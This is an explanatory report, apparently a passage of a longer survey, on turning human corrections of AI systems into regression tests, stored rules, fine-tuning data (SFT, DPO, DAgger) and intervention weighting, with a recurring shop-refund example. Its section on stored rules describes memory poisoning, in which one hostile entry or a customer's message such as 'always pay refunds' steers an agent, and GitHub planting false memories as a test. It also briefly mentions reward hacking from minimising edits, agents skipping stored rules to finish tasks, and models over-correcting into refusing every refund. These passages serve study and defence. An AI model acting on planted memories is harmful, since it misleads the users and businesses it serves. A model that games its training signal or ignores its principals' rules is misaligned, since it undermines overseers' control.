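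Among the orders the model picked out, the share for which workers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Because orders were randomly assigned to the algorithms, the new algorithm very likely caused both changes. The cause of the improvement in Tax AI is less certain. Miller reports that the new packing algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, since the time saved is worth more than the extra cardboard.

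Packing time is the more important result, because any system will receive fewer overrides if it proposes what people would have done anyway, even when those people are wrong. Suppose the shop's employees often grant late refunds to avoid an argument. An assistant that predicted this and offered the refund would rarely need correcting, but it would cost the shop money. The warehouse prediction was also imprecise. Under the old algorithm, workers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the selected orders, so many orders probably got a larger box than they needed.

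### Why a fixed failure should stay in the tests

A **regression** is a fault in something that used to work, often a side effect of another change. A regression test reruns an old case to detect such faults. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes regression tests from capability tests, which contain tasks the agent still often fails. An agent should pass nearly all of its regression tests. Once it reliably passes a capability test, the team can move that test to the regression set. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures, and a company that keeps good records of corrections already has the material to write them.

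Regressions are common when AI agents write the fixes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models 280 series of programming requests. Depending on the model, 37% to 55% of the first failures in a series were regressions, in which the agent carried out the request but broke something else. In 1,111 of 1,251 such cases, the agent broke something it had built for an earlier request. It no longer had the earlier conversation and had never seen the tests. A language model assigned the causes, so the shares are approximate. An agent that can run the tests for earlier fixes, as Codex can in Tax AI, might notice the damage before an engineer sees the change.

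For the refund case, the test would contain the customer's message, the purchase date and the policy. A reply would pass if it declined the refund and offered the warranty repair, regardless of wording. The shop also needs a test in which the customer writes on day 12 and should get her money back. Otherwise an assistant that refused every refund would pass. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its chatbot, and wrote tests for questions that call for a search and questions that don't.

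Rerunning an old case is hard because the model may answer differently each time and the customer's order may have changed in the shop's database. *Chronicle* (2026) deals with this by replaying a recorded run and letting developers choose which parts run afresh. The shop could replay the old policy and purchase date from the record and run only the new prompt. In a trial with six recorded failures, the tests detected every failure without the fix and passed with it. Six failures is a small sample, but the method would make good use of a stored trace.

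The team should run the whole test set whenever a change could affect the answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists changes to the model or its supplier, the prompt templates, and the ranking of search results, as well as major updates to the documents. NVIDIA keeps about 300 questions with known answers for this purpose, according to Shukla and colleagues (2026 version).

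Atreja and colleagues turn the idea into a rule for accepting a new version. Let f be the version's score on the task and r the number of questions in the regression set that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Their system looks for the version with

the highest f, subject to r ≤ 2

They limit failures to a fixed number because a percentage would allow more of them as the test set grew. But a strict limit can also be exceeded by chance. If each of 300 sound cases passes 99% of the time, an average of three will fail per run, and all 300 will pass in only about 5% of runs. A team therefore has to rerun failed cases before blaming the new version.

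A company that watches only its live figures for signs of trouble can get false alarms and miss rare errors. Ren and Ahn randomly split SharpInsight's users into two halves 4,000 times. The halves did not really differ, but a simple comparison of seven figures raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift a rate. A stricter method reduced this to 4.5% but was less sensitive. It could detect a rise in failed answers four times out of five only if the rise was at least 3.2 percentage points. The normal failure rate was 3.6%, so failures would have had to almost double. An error that affects one refund in a thousand would not show up in such figures, but a test for that error could reveal it before release.

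Tests can be wrong as well. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. After researchers corrected several such faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. Ren and Ahn found that their graders had received only about 6% of the text of a typical long report. The graders rated 90% of a set of 20 reports free of contradictions when given shortened versions, but only one of the 20 when given the full text.

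A set of old failures also can't cover faults that nobody has met yet. Anthropic's tests showed no problem with the harmful instruction before the company added it to Claude Code's prompt. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop, and the company now runs a broad set for every change to that prompt. Passing the cases that guided a fix doesn't prove that the fix works for similar ones, either. If the shop has 40 corrected refund drafts, it could use 30 to develop the fix and the other ten to check it.

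Old cases cost money to run and take time to maintain, but months of passes are a poor reason to delete one, because the next model or prompt may bring the fault back. If the shop extends its refund period to 45 days, however, the correct reply on day 41 is to pay the $80, and somebody has to change the expected answer or the test will reject a good version.

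## Storing corrections as rules that an agent follows

Repairing a prompt or a document requires an engineer, who usually waits until the same correction has come up several times. A stored rule, such as the one telling the shop's assistant to decline late refunds and offer the warranty, can come from a single correction and take effect the same day.

The bank agent described earlier wrote rules of this kind for itself. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system for coding agents and measures how often an agent follows a rule it has been given.

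### From a correction to a rule

TellOnce first checks whether a message contains a lasting correction. "Refactor this file" is a task. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" (outside code that a program relies on) is a limit that ends with the task. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" is a rule, which the system stores without waiting for the user to repeat it. In a test with 192 instructions, the system accepted 113 of the 120 that should last, rejected all 48 that concerned a single task, and held back all 24 that left unclear when they should apply.

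The system then works out where the rule applies, under what conditions and with what exceptions. It can use the recent conversation to see what the user was referring to, but the requirement has to come from the user's words. If the scope stays unclear, the system creates no active rule. This could easily happen in the refund case, where it's unclear from the employee's comment, "Day 41, limit is 30", whether the limit also covers faulty goods.

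The system then compares the correction with the existing rules. "Be detailed this time" doesn't change a stored preference for short answers, but "from now on, be more detailed" does. In 16 test cases from real logs, the system chose the right kind of update 15 times, and in 13 of the 16 it also picked the right rule to update. Most of its mistakes involved several rules with similar meanings.

In later tasks, a language model selects the rules that apply and adds them to the agent's prompt, with a reminder that the user's current instructions take precedence. Some rules also have an automatic check. Ordinary code checks a few simple rules, such as a word limit, and a language model checks the rest. If a check fails, the system can block an action, ask for changes to a file, or send a reply back for revision. The refund rule would go to the language model because it has a condition, even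 though ordinary code can compare two dates.

Many rules never get a check. In another test, 19 of 31 rules depended on things the software could not observe, and only eight of the other 12 got a check that passed all its trial cases. A clear rule without a check is still used as guidance.

### Having a rule and obeying it

Zhou and colleagues tested how much stored corrections change behaviour, using 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents. They extracted 142 records, each pairing a correction with behaviour that went against it. They turned 19 of these into test tasks and drew the rules and memories from the other 123. Across the tasks, they checked for 29 preferences that the instructions did not mention, such as deleting temporary files before finishing. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

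| What the agent received | Preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, an existing memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the written rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 written rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions and checks | 70.1% |

Storing a correction as a rule does not ensure that an agent follows it. Even when the agents were shown every rule, they failed to follow 45% of the preferences. Showing them only the relevant rules didn't help, so they probably weren't overlooking the right rule among the others. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan but didn't carry it out, and others treated it as less important than finishing the task.

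Conditions and checks helped considerably, but the experiment added both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The percentages also reflect one person's preferences and could be quite different for someone else.

A larger experiment tested the whole process, from the first correction to later behaviour. A language model simulated three users with fixed preferences, who corrected the agent during a series of practice tasks. The researchers then froze the stored rules and gave the agent new tasks with no further corrections. The tasks came from ClawArena, a benchmark in which the information changes as the agent works, and from the travel-planning part of another benchmark, MemoryArena. The table gives the share of questions on which the agent broke at least one preference. PGMem was the best of the rival memory systems.

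| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as plain text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 68.8% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 16.8% | 13.6% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 12.6% |
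| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 14.5% |

On ClawArena, selecting and checking the rules reduced violations by between 17 and 20 points compared with plain text. In travel planning, most of the reduction came from the plain rules, and the rest of the system removed only another three or four points. A more capable model didn't necessarily follow preferences better. Sol answered about 92% of the travel questions correctly and Luna about 57%. Sol still broke slightly more preferences on ClawArena, although it also ran with a lower reasoning setting.

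GPT-6 Luna simulated the users, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the results. It scored replies without being told which method had produced them, but a checker and a scorer built on the same model may miss the same violations, which would make TellOnce look better than it is. Real users are also hard to imitate. When Zhou and colleagues compared their simulation procedure with the real corrections of five AI researchers, the procedure was good at predicting when a person would object, but it identified the preference behind the objection only about two thirds of the time.

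TellOnce had a much smaller effect on the quality of the work itself. On a set of coding tasks, it raised the score of the agent's first attempt from 36.4 to 38.2 with Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 with Sol. After further exchanges with the simulated user, the gain was 0.6 points with Luna and 5.4 with Sol.

An agent also can't follow a rule that never reaches it. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four months of work for four users with preferences about things like how much an assistant should explain and when it should ask before acting. Three of the memory systems they tested searched their stores for text related to the user's latest message. These searches supplied an applicable preference in only 7 of 334 sampled cases. A fourth system, which put a running summary of the whole history into the prompt, supplied one in 60 of 111 cases. In one example, a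 search found a reminder that the assistant had sent without being asked, but not the user's objection to it.

Agents sometimes failed to follow a preference well even when it was stated directly. For the five settings that agents found hardest to carry out, they chose the right setting 96% of the time when the preference was stated, but only 59% of their replies followed it well. One agent chose to hide its reasoning and then listed three reasons for its answer.

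### Microsoft's correction memory

Microsoft's *Power Apps MCP server introduces closed-loop learning for enterprise agents* (2026) describes a feature that applies one employee's corrections across an organisation. A data-entry tool reads documents such as invoices and fills in a form, which an employee checks. When the employee changes "UK" to "United Kingdom", the tool stores the correction and retrieves it for similar invoices.

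Periodically, the software also merges the stored corrections into general rules and writes them into the prompt, so that the tool expands "USA" even if nobody has corrected that abbreviation. The new prompt first runs in the background on the same documents as the current one. If it performs better in a statistical test, it automatically replaces the current prompt.

Microsoft claims that this reduced the share of fields that users had to edit from 64% to 48% in a simulation before release, using 100 invoices from the UK Electoral Commission. It also says users had to correct 1,045 fewer fields out of 4,277, but a drop of 16 percentage points would be only about 680 fields. Microsoft mentions four configurations but gives accuracy scores for only two, the original prompt and the one with merged rules, so the effect of the stored memories alone is unknown.

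The clearest gain was in the country field, where accuracy rose from 11% to 78% once the tool had learned to write names in full. An administrator could have added that instruction to the prompt in one sentence, and Microsoft reports no comparison with a prompt that contained it. Microsoft's documentation, *Work with Power Apps MCP Server*, labels the server a preview that is not meant for production use. According to Microsoft, an employee currently has to approve every record before the tool saves it. This gives people a chance to catch a bad rule.

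### How stored rules go wrong

An agent can **apply a rule too widely**. In Li and colleagues' simulation, one user asked the assistant to handle personal tasks one at a time. With the summary file, the assistant usually did the same at work, where the user wanted it to organise several topics together. When a user's preferences differed between work and private life, assistants with the file got both right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for assistants with no memory. The file did help assistants keep up when a preference changed over time. The shop's assistant could make the same mistake by applying the refund rule to headphones that arrived broken.

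As rules accumulate, conflicts become more likely and the right rule becomes harder to find. When Zhou and colleagues increased TellOnce's library from 47 rules to 497, the share of relevant rules that TellOnce found fell from 93.3% to 80.0%, and the share of its selected rules that were relevant fell from 84.8% to 70.2%.

Rules stored in different places can also contradict each other. Bugbot, a code-review tool from the software company Cursor, creates rules from developers' reactions to its comments. In a request on Cursor's forum, *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a customer complains that these rules exist only in Bugbot's dashboard and can conflict with the rules the team keeps alongside its code. The customer proposes that an agent look for contradictions and a person approve each rule before it joins the main set. *Self-Improving AI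 Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a system that avoids keeping rules in a second place by writing them into an instruction file with a full history of changes.

One person's mistake can affect everyone who shares the memory. If the employee in the refund case misread the purchase date, a rule based on that correction would make colleagues' drafts wrong too. One precaution is to wait for more evidence before activating a rule. According to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, Bugbot starts with candidate rules, activates those that gain support and disables those that stop being useful. Microsoft's parallel test has a similar purpose. Neither precaution helps much if most employees make the same mistake, because their corrections will then support the wrong rule.

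Undoing a shared mistake can also be difficult. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that a retraction has to reach every copy derived from the original entry. If software has already merged a wrong correction into a general prompt, deleting the stored correction may not remove its effect. In Microsoft's code editor, telling the agent to forget a memory stored online only marks it down, and Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* directs users to a settings page to delete it permanently. Moore (2026), in *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive*, announced a memory for Microsoft agents that remain in service when employees leave, so former employees' mistakes could remain too unless there is a way to find and remove bad entries.

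**Stale rules** were a main concern for the code-hosting company GitHub when it designed a memory for its Copilot agents. GitHub (2026) stores each fact about a project with references to the lines of code that support it. Before using a fact, the agent checks those lines and, if they have changed, can store a corrected version of the fact. The shop could link its refund rule to the relevant paragraph of the returns policy, so the assistant would notice when the limit changed to 45 days.

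GitHub also deletes any memory that goes unused for 28 days. That suits code that changes every week, but a tax firm would lose a rule for an annual form long before it needed the rule again. Personal preferences are harder to verify because the agent can't check them against code, and GitHub leaves the agent to judge whether they still apply.

**Malicious corrections** can persist in the same way. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that a single hostile entry can influence an agent for a long time, and that agents designed to store and retrieve memories more readily are easier to attack. GitHub creates facts about a project only from the activity of people who are allowed to change its code. When it planted false memories as a test, its agents consistently detected them. But those memories contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent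 lines, so an attacker who cited real code might do better. At the shop, customers' messages should never create rules, because a customer could write that the assistant must always pay refunds.

### When to write a rule and when to retrain

A rule is the better choice when someone can state the correction in a sentence or two, especially if it applies to only one customer or is likely to change. The 30-day limit fits this description. Rules are also easy to read and switch off, and a company can use them without access to the model's weights.

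Some evidence from real use suggests that stored knowledge helps. In GitHub's randomised tests, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. The memories included facts that the agents had discovered on their own, so the result doesn't isolate the value of corrections.

Retraining makes more sense for a pattern that is easier to demonstrate than to describe, such as the tone of several hundred rewritten replies. It may also suit a habit that persists despite a clear instruction, like the unwanted explanations in Li and colleagues' simulation. A large set of rules also adds work to every task, because software has to select and check them. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Microsoft tested their rules against a model fine-tuned on the same corrections, so no one has measured when retraining becomes the better choice. The shop could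 start with a rule and keep the corrected replies for retraining in case the rule isn't enough.

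## Fine-tuning a model on human corrections

If the assistant keeps promising late refunds despite the rule, the shop can fine-tune the model on the drafts its employees have rewritten. Someone first has to confirm that the corrections are right, because an override suggests an error but doesn't prove one. The developers can then train the model to imitate the corrected reply, or to prefer it to the rejected draft. If a person took over partway through a task with many steps, the developers can also give extra weight to the moments around the takeover.

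### Imitating the corrected output

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the weights so that the replies people wrote become more probable. Let x be the input, y⁺ the corrected reply and π the model in training. With n corrections, training looks for the weights that give the highest value of

(1/n) · Σ log π(y⁺ | x)

In the refund case, training on the employee's reply makes the model more likely to decline the refund and offer a repair when the input contains a 30-day limit and a purchase made 41 days ago. The method does not use the deleted draft. It also teaches the model everything else in the employee's reply, such as a hurried tone or a second mistake the employee overlooked.

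### Preferring the correction to the draft

A developer who has kept the draft can build a preference pair. For the refund case it would look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | The shop's instructions, the 30-day policy, the purchase date (3 September) and the customer's message of 14 October asking for her $80 back |
| Preferred output | "I'm sorry, but the refund period for your headphones ended on 3 October. They are still under warranty, so we can repair them for you." |
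| Rejected output | "I'm sorry the headphones didn't work out. We will refund the full $80." |

The data format in OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* has the same three parts. The method of that name comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and developers usually call it DPO. Earlier methods first trained a separate model to score replies and then trained the language model to earn high scores. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs. With y⁻ for the rejected draft, the loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is

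loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the corrected reply has become since then, and the second does the same for the draft. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A higher setting of β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

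At the start the model and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the corrected reply by 10 and lowers that of the draft by 10, the difference between the logarithms is 20. Multiplying it by β gives 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the loss falls to 0.13. Rafailov and colleagues show that the updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

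The loss depends only on the difference. If the log-probability of the corrected reply falls by 10 and that of the draft by 30, the difference is again 20 and the loss is again 0.13, but the model has become less likely to write the reply the shop wants. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. In the experiments in *DPO-Shift* (2025), the average likelihood of the preferred answers across the test set fell.

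*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies that link the problem to pairs whose two answers are very similar. Human corrections can produce such pairs, since an edited draft may differ from the original by one figure. Yet *DCRM* (2025) proposes that the best pairs differ a lot in the respects that matter and little in anything else, and a careful edit largely fits that description. A small edit shows the model precisely what to change, but it may also be the kind of pair on which DPO is most likely to fail. Adding the imitation loss is one remedy, because it directly rewards making the corrected reply more likely.

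*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compared these options. A small model wrote summaries and emails, and a larger one simulated a user who edited them to fit hidden preferences, such as a professional greeting. One simulated user corrected everything that went against the preferences, while another corrected only some of it each time. After training on 10,000 or 20,000 edits, each model did 200 new tasks for the thorough user. The table shows how much editing the drafts still needed, relative to their length, so lower is better.

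| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation worked much better for summaries when the edits were thorough, which makes sense because a half-corrected reply is a poor example to copy. Preference training only needs the edited reply to be better than the original, and it did well on emails with either kind of edit. On summaries with thorough edits, it made the results worse. Models trained with the preference loss also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues had to cut off the repetitions before scoring. Combining the two losses worked far better than either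 alone on summaries, but no better than preference training on emails. A developer can't know in advance which method will work best. Real users may also edit less consistently than a model working from a list of preferences.

Developers can also train the model to minimise how much people edit its output. Misra and colleagues analysed this approach mathematically but did not test it, and it risks the reward hacking described earlier.

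### Why the agent's own mistakes matter

Unlike a refund draft, which is a single step, a fifty-step task poses a further problem because each action changes the situation the agent faces next. Suppose someone trains a program to drive in a racing game by recording an expert's laps. The expert never drifts onto the grass, so the recordings don't show how to get back to the road. Once the program drifts, it is in a situation its training data doesn't cover, and its next action is likely to be worse.

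Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, gave the standard account of this problem and a solution, which they tested on a racing game among other tasks. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert encounters. J is the total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. For a learner π that has only imitated an expert π*, the guarantee is

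J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The number of extra mistakes can grow with the square of the run's length, T, because the chance of making a first mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε, and after it the learner may get all the remaining steps wrong, up to T of them. With 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the learner could average as many as 25 extra mistakes, half the run.

Their solution is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

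1. Train a first version on the expert's own runs.
2. Let the current version act, with the expert sharing control at first if it is still weak.
3. For every situation it reaches, record what the expert would have done there.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new version, and go back to step 2.
5. At the end, keep the version that does best on a validation test.

The expert now gives advice about the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. After enough rounds, at least one version satisfies

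J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + O(1)

Here ε is the error rate that the best single version could achieve over all the situations reached during training, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task. The value u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If u is 1 and ε is again 1%, the extra cost over 50 steps is 0.5 plus the constant. If a mistake can't be undone, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Both formulas describe worst cases, and many agents will do better.

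This is the theoretical argument for training on recent corrections of a company's own system, which show what to do after the mistakes that system makes. Corrections of last year's model may concern mistakes that the current one no longer makes. But DAgger's proof assumes that an expert labels every situation, including those the learner handled well. A reviewer at work labels only the situations where they stepped in, so a log of corrections is a smaller and more selective dataset.

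Researchers have adapted the idea to language-model agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports that an agent's situations move further from the expert's as a run goes on, so its method has the agent begin a task and an expert model finish it. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a small model and a stronger one take turns at software problems, with the stronger one supplying a label at every turn. Two small models trained this way solved 27.3% and 29.8% of a standard test set, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative method. That alternative also trained on the small model's own attempts, so training on those attempts can't alone explain the gain. In both studies the corrector was a model, which will answer at every step, unlike an accountant or support employee.

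### Giving takeovers extra weight

Human-controlled steps usually make up a small part of the recorded data. If a person controlled 5,000 of 100,000 steps and every step counts equally, the corrections make up 5% of the total weight in training. To raise that share to half, a developer multiplies the weight of each human-controlled step by 10 (50% divided by 5%) and the weight of every other step by about 0.53 (50% divided by 95%).

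Most work of this kind concerns robots. *DexHiL* (2026), a study of robot hands, raises the share of interventions in the training data by keeping only the part of each trial with a takeover that runs from the last takeover to the end of the task. This prevents the robot from learning the steps that led to the failure, but it also discards whatever the robot did well before that takeover.

Other methods look more closely at which parts of the data deserve weight. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier system, RLIF, that gives the robot a negative score when a person takes over, so it can learn from the takeover even if the person then steers badly. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) weights each short stretch of movement by whether it brought the task closer to completion, so good stretches of a failed attempt still count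 and detours in a successful one count for less. The method reached 91% success after a few rounds.

*BEE* (2026) observes that people correct a robot consistently in some directions of movement and variably in others. Its method has the robot follow the human closely where the corrections agree and gives it more freedom where they don't. On average, the method succeeded in 91.2% of attempts, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. Similarly, employees correcting refund drafts might all remove the promise of a refund but each word the apology differently, in which case only the removal would be worth learning.

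In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence used both human takeovers and the robots' own practice to train robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. A separate model estimates how many steps remain until a task succeeds. The software uses this estimate to mark each recorded action as positive or negative, and the robot's model trains on all the actions with their marks. When the robot is in use, its model is given the positive mark, so it produces the kind of action that had that mark in training. The software always marks a person's actions during a correction as positive, which assumes that people correct well.

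For box assembly, each round of training used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which an operator could take over. The number of boxes finished per hour fell after the first round but was double the starting figure after the second. The robot then folded and labelled a box within the ten-minute limit in about 90% of attempts.

The experiment doesn't show how much the takeovers contributed, because no version was trained on this task without them. In other tests, robots improved a lot through practice alone. Robots folding T-shirts and shorts became 50% more productive over two rounds, and in another test, a robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up in 97% of attempts. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find on its own. They say that taking over disrupts the task, that the quality of corrections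 varies even among experts, and that corrections don't teach finer points such as speed.

### Airbnb's pilot in customer support

*Agent-in-the-Loop*, a paper from the holiday-rental company Airbnb, gives the fullest account of training on corrections in an ordinary workplace. In Airbnb's support software, a retrieval model searches about 10,000 documents for 75 candidates, a ranking model picks the best eight, and a language model drafts two replies from them. Before the pilot, annotators labelled the data offline, in spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool, and updating the models took three months.

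In the pilot, 40 support employees annotated more than 5,000 cases while messaging with customers in the United States. The four types of annotation covered their preferences, their use of the drafts, any missing knowledge, and the relevance of each document used to write the drafts. An update now took weeks.

Human reviewers and a language model checked whether the annotations matched what the employees did next. A mismatch would be, for example, an employee rejecting a draft for its formatting and then using the same formatting in the reply. Agreement was higher than for offline annotation on all three types that Airbnb could compare. It rose from 0.64 to 0.83 for preferences, from 0.72 to 0.78 for use, and from 0.44 to 0.92 for relevance.

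| Measure | Before | After offline annotation | After live annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents found among the first 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap between documents cited by the model and by people | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

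People who compared replies preferred the retrained system's in 60% of cases and the old system's in 33%. Employees also used the retrained system's drafts 4.5% more often. These gains over the old system are fairly convincing. The advantage over offline annotation is smaller and less certain, partly because the test cases came from the live annotations, which favours models trained on the same source.

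The filtering test also casts doubt on the benefit of live annotation. Before training, a language model removed examples that ignored the instructions or seemed inconsistent. This cut 14.3% of the examples for the retrieval and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the writing model. Without the filter, the share of relevant documents found fell from 70.8% to 67.0% and citation overlap fell from 0.131 to 0.112, while the other measures hardly changed. The unfiltered figures for retrieval, ranking and citations are identical to those for offline annotation. If the tables are correct, live annotation was no better than offline annotation on these measures without the filter, but the match could be a mistake. Either way, some of the improvement credited to live annotation came from the filter.

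Airbnb also tested whether employees could annotate after answering the customer, since live chat leaves no time to do it during the conversation. In about 2,000 cases, the delay made no real difference to three of the four types of annotation. For missing knowledge, agreement was 76.5% when employees recorded it immediately and 63.9% when they did it later, perhaps because they had forgotten what they looked up. The company recommends recording missing knowledge immediately when there is time and leaving the other types until afterwards.

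Each type of annotation took a median of one to two minutes, so a full set took very roughly six minutes. At about 11 cases a day, each employee spent about an hour a day annotating. Airbnb reports that participants still remained about as productive as their colleagues, but warns that people may tire of the task over a longer period.

Larger models gained less. When the company repeated the training with other models, a 3-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score rose from 0.37 to 0.64, while a 70-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 0.63 to 0.64. A company that already uses a strong model may benefit more from better documents than from fine-tuning.

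### Using interventions to locate the fault

While Airbnb's employees showed the models what to write, Zavattari and colleagues treated an intervention as evidence of which computation inside the model had just failed. In their small test environment, the agent sees three items and a one-line request, such as a request to send the draft addressed to Sam. The agent should act if only one item fits and ask if the request is ambiguous. A rule-based program stands in for the human overseer and intervenes when the agent asks needlessly.

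The researchers found a point in each of five models where adjusting the internal activity turned most needless questions into correct actions. In four of the models, the internal activity already indicated that the request was clear, yet the model still asked. Training those models to detect ambiguity better would have targeted an ability they already had. Telling the model in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions didn't work either. In three runs with one of the models, the overseer's interventions rose from 67 to 80, from 65 to 66 and from 72 to 82.

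The researchers measured success by how much work remained for the overseer, which they call its **burden**:

B = (W + 2I) / N

N is the number of tasks, W the number the overseer watched, and I the number of interventions among those. An intervention costs twice as much as watching. The overseer watches less often as its trust in the agent grows, and more often after it has had to intervene. In one run with Microsoft's model Phi-4, the overseer watched 61 of 200 tasks and intervened in 10, so

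B = (61 + 2 × 10) / 200 = 0.405

After one of the edits, the overseer watched 48 tasks and intervened in 5, so the burden was (48 + 10) / 200 = 0.29, a reduction of 28%. Total failures, including those the overseer missed, fell by 64%, from 28 to 10. The burden fell less because most of it came from watching. It also gives a needless question the same weight as a wrong action and leaves out mistakes that nobody watched, so a company using it would need to count failures separately.

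Zavattari and colleagues then tried to build the correction into the weights by training each model on the overseer's corrections and its own replies to tasks it had handled well. The **localised edit** changed only the layers around the point they had found, while plain imitation could change all layers. To pass, a version had to halve the interventions and the burden, and lose no more than 10 necessary questions per 100 or so ambiguous requests and no more than 5 points on a test of general ability.

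| Model | Localised edit | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed all 3 runs | Failed all 3; 11 to 14 fewer necessary questions |
| gemma-2-2b | Failed its only run; never asked at all | Passed its only run |
| OLMo-3-7B | Failed all 3; 12 to 15 fewer necessary questions | Passed all 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Failed all 3; 51 to 92 fewer necessary questions | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed all 3 |

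Imitation passed 9 of 13 runs and the localised edit passed 4. The researchers twice wrote down a rule for predicting which method would suit a new model, and both rules failed. Imitation is therefore the better first choice, but it can go wrong where a narrower edit works, as it did with Qwen. All five models are small, and the requests were far simpler than real work, so the results are weak evidence of how often either method would fail in a deployed system.

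### Forgetting and over-correction

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so training that improves refund replies can make it worse at something else. In all three runs with Qwen, imitation introduced a new fault, in which the model asked again after the user had already answered. This happened in 9 to 15 of every 100 tasks, even though the training data included examples of good behaviour to preserve.

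The usual precaution is to mix old examples with new ones. When Airbnb continued training the previous version of its ranking model on a mixture, the ranking of documents was 8% more precise on old cases and 4% more precise on recent ones than after training on new data alone. It used one part old data to two parts new for the ranking model, and equal parts for the model that writes replies.

As a different precaution, Amin and colleagues started each round from the original pre-trained model and trained it on everything collected for the task so far, which kept small changes from building up over the rounds. A company can do this only if it keeps its old corrections. It also has a commercial reason to keep them, because a model fine-tuned through a supplier stops working when the supplier retires the underlying model. OpenAI now offers preference fine-tuning only to eligible existing customers,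 who can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027 at the latest. The largest model it covers shuts down on 14 January 2027. If the shop has kept its corrections, it could use them to train a replacement elsewhere.

Over-correction happens when the model learns a cruder rule than the corrections were meant to teach. If all 300 of the shop's examples decline a late refund, the model can fit them perfectly by declining every refund. The gemma model made the same kind of mistake after its localised edit: it acted on all 100 ambiguous requests without asking a question. The researchers then varied how many of its 26 layers could change. With three layers, the model couldn't learn the corrections. With eight to twelve, it learned never to ask. It learned to act on clear requests and keep asking about ambiguous ones only when 18 layers could change.

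More varied examples can rule out the crude lesson. The shop should include cases where customers wrote on day 12 and got their money back, and drafts that employees checked and left alone. *OopsieRecover* handles the same problem in robots by having a model propose several explanations of a correction. It then compares each explanation with all the available interventions and looks for explanations that are neither too narrow nor too permissive. With only one or two corrections, there is little to compare the explanations with.

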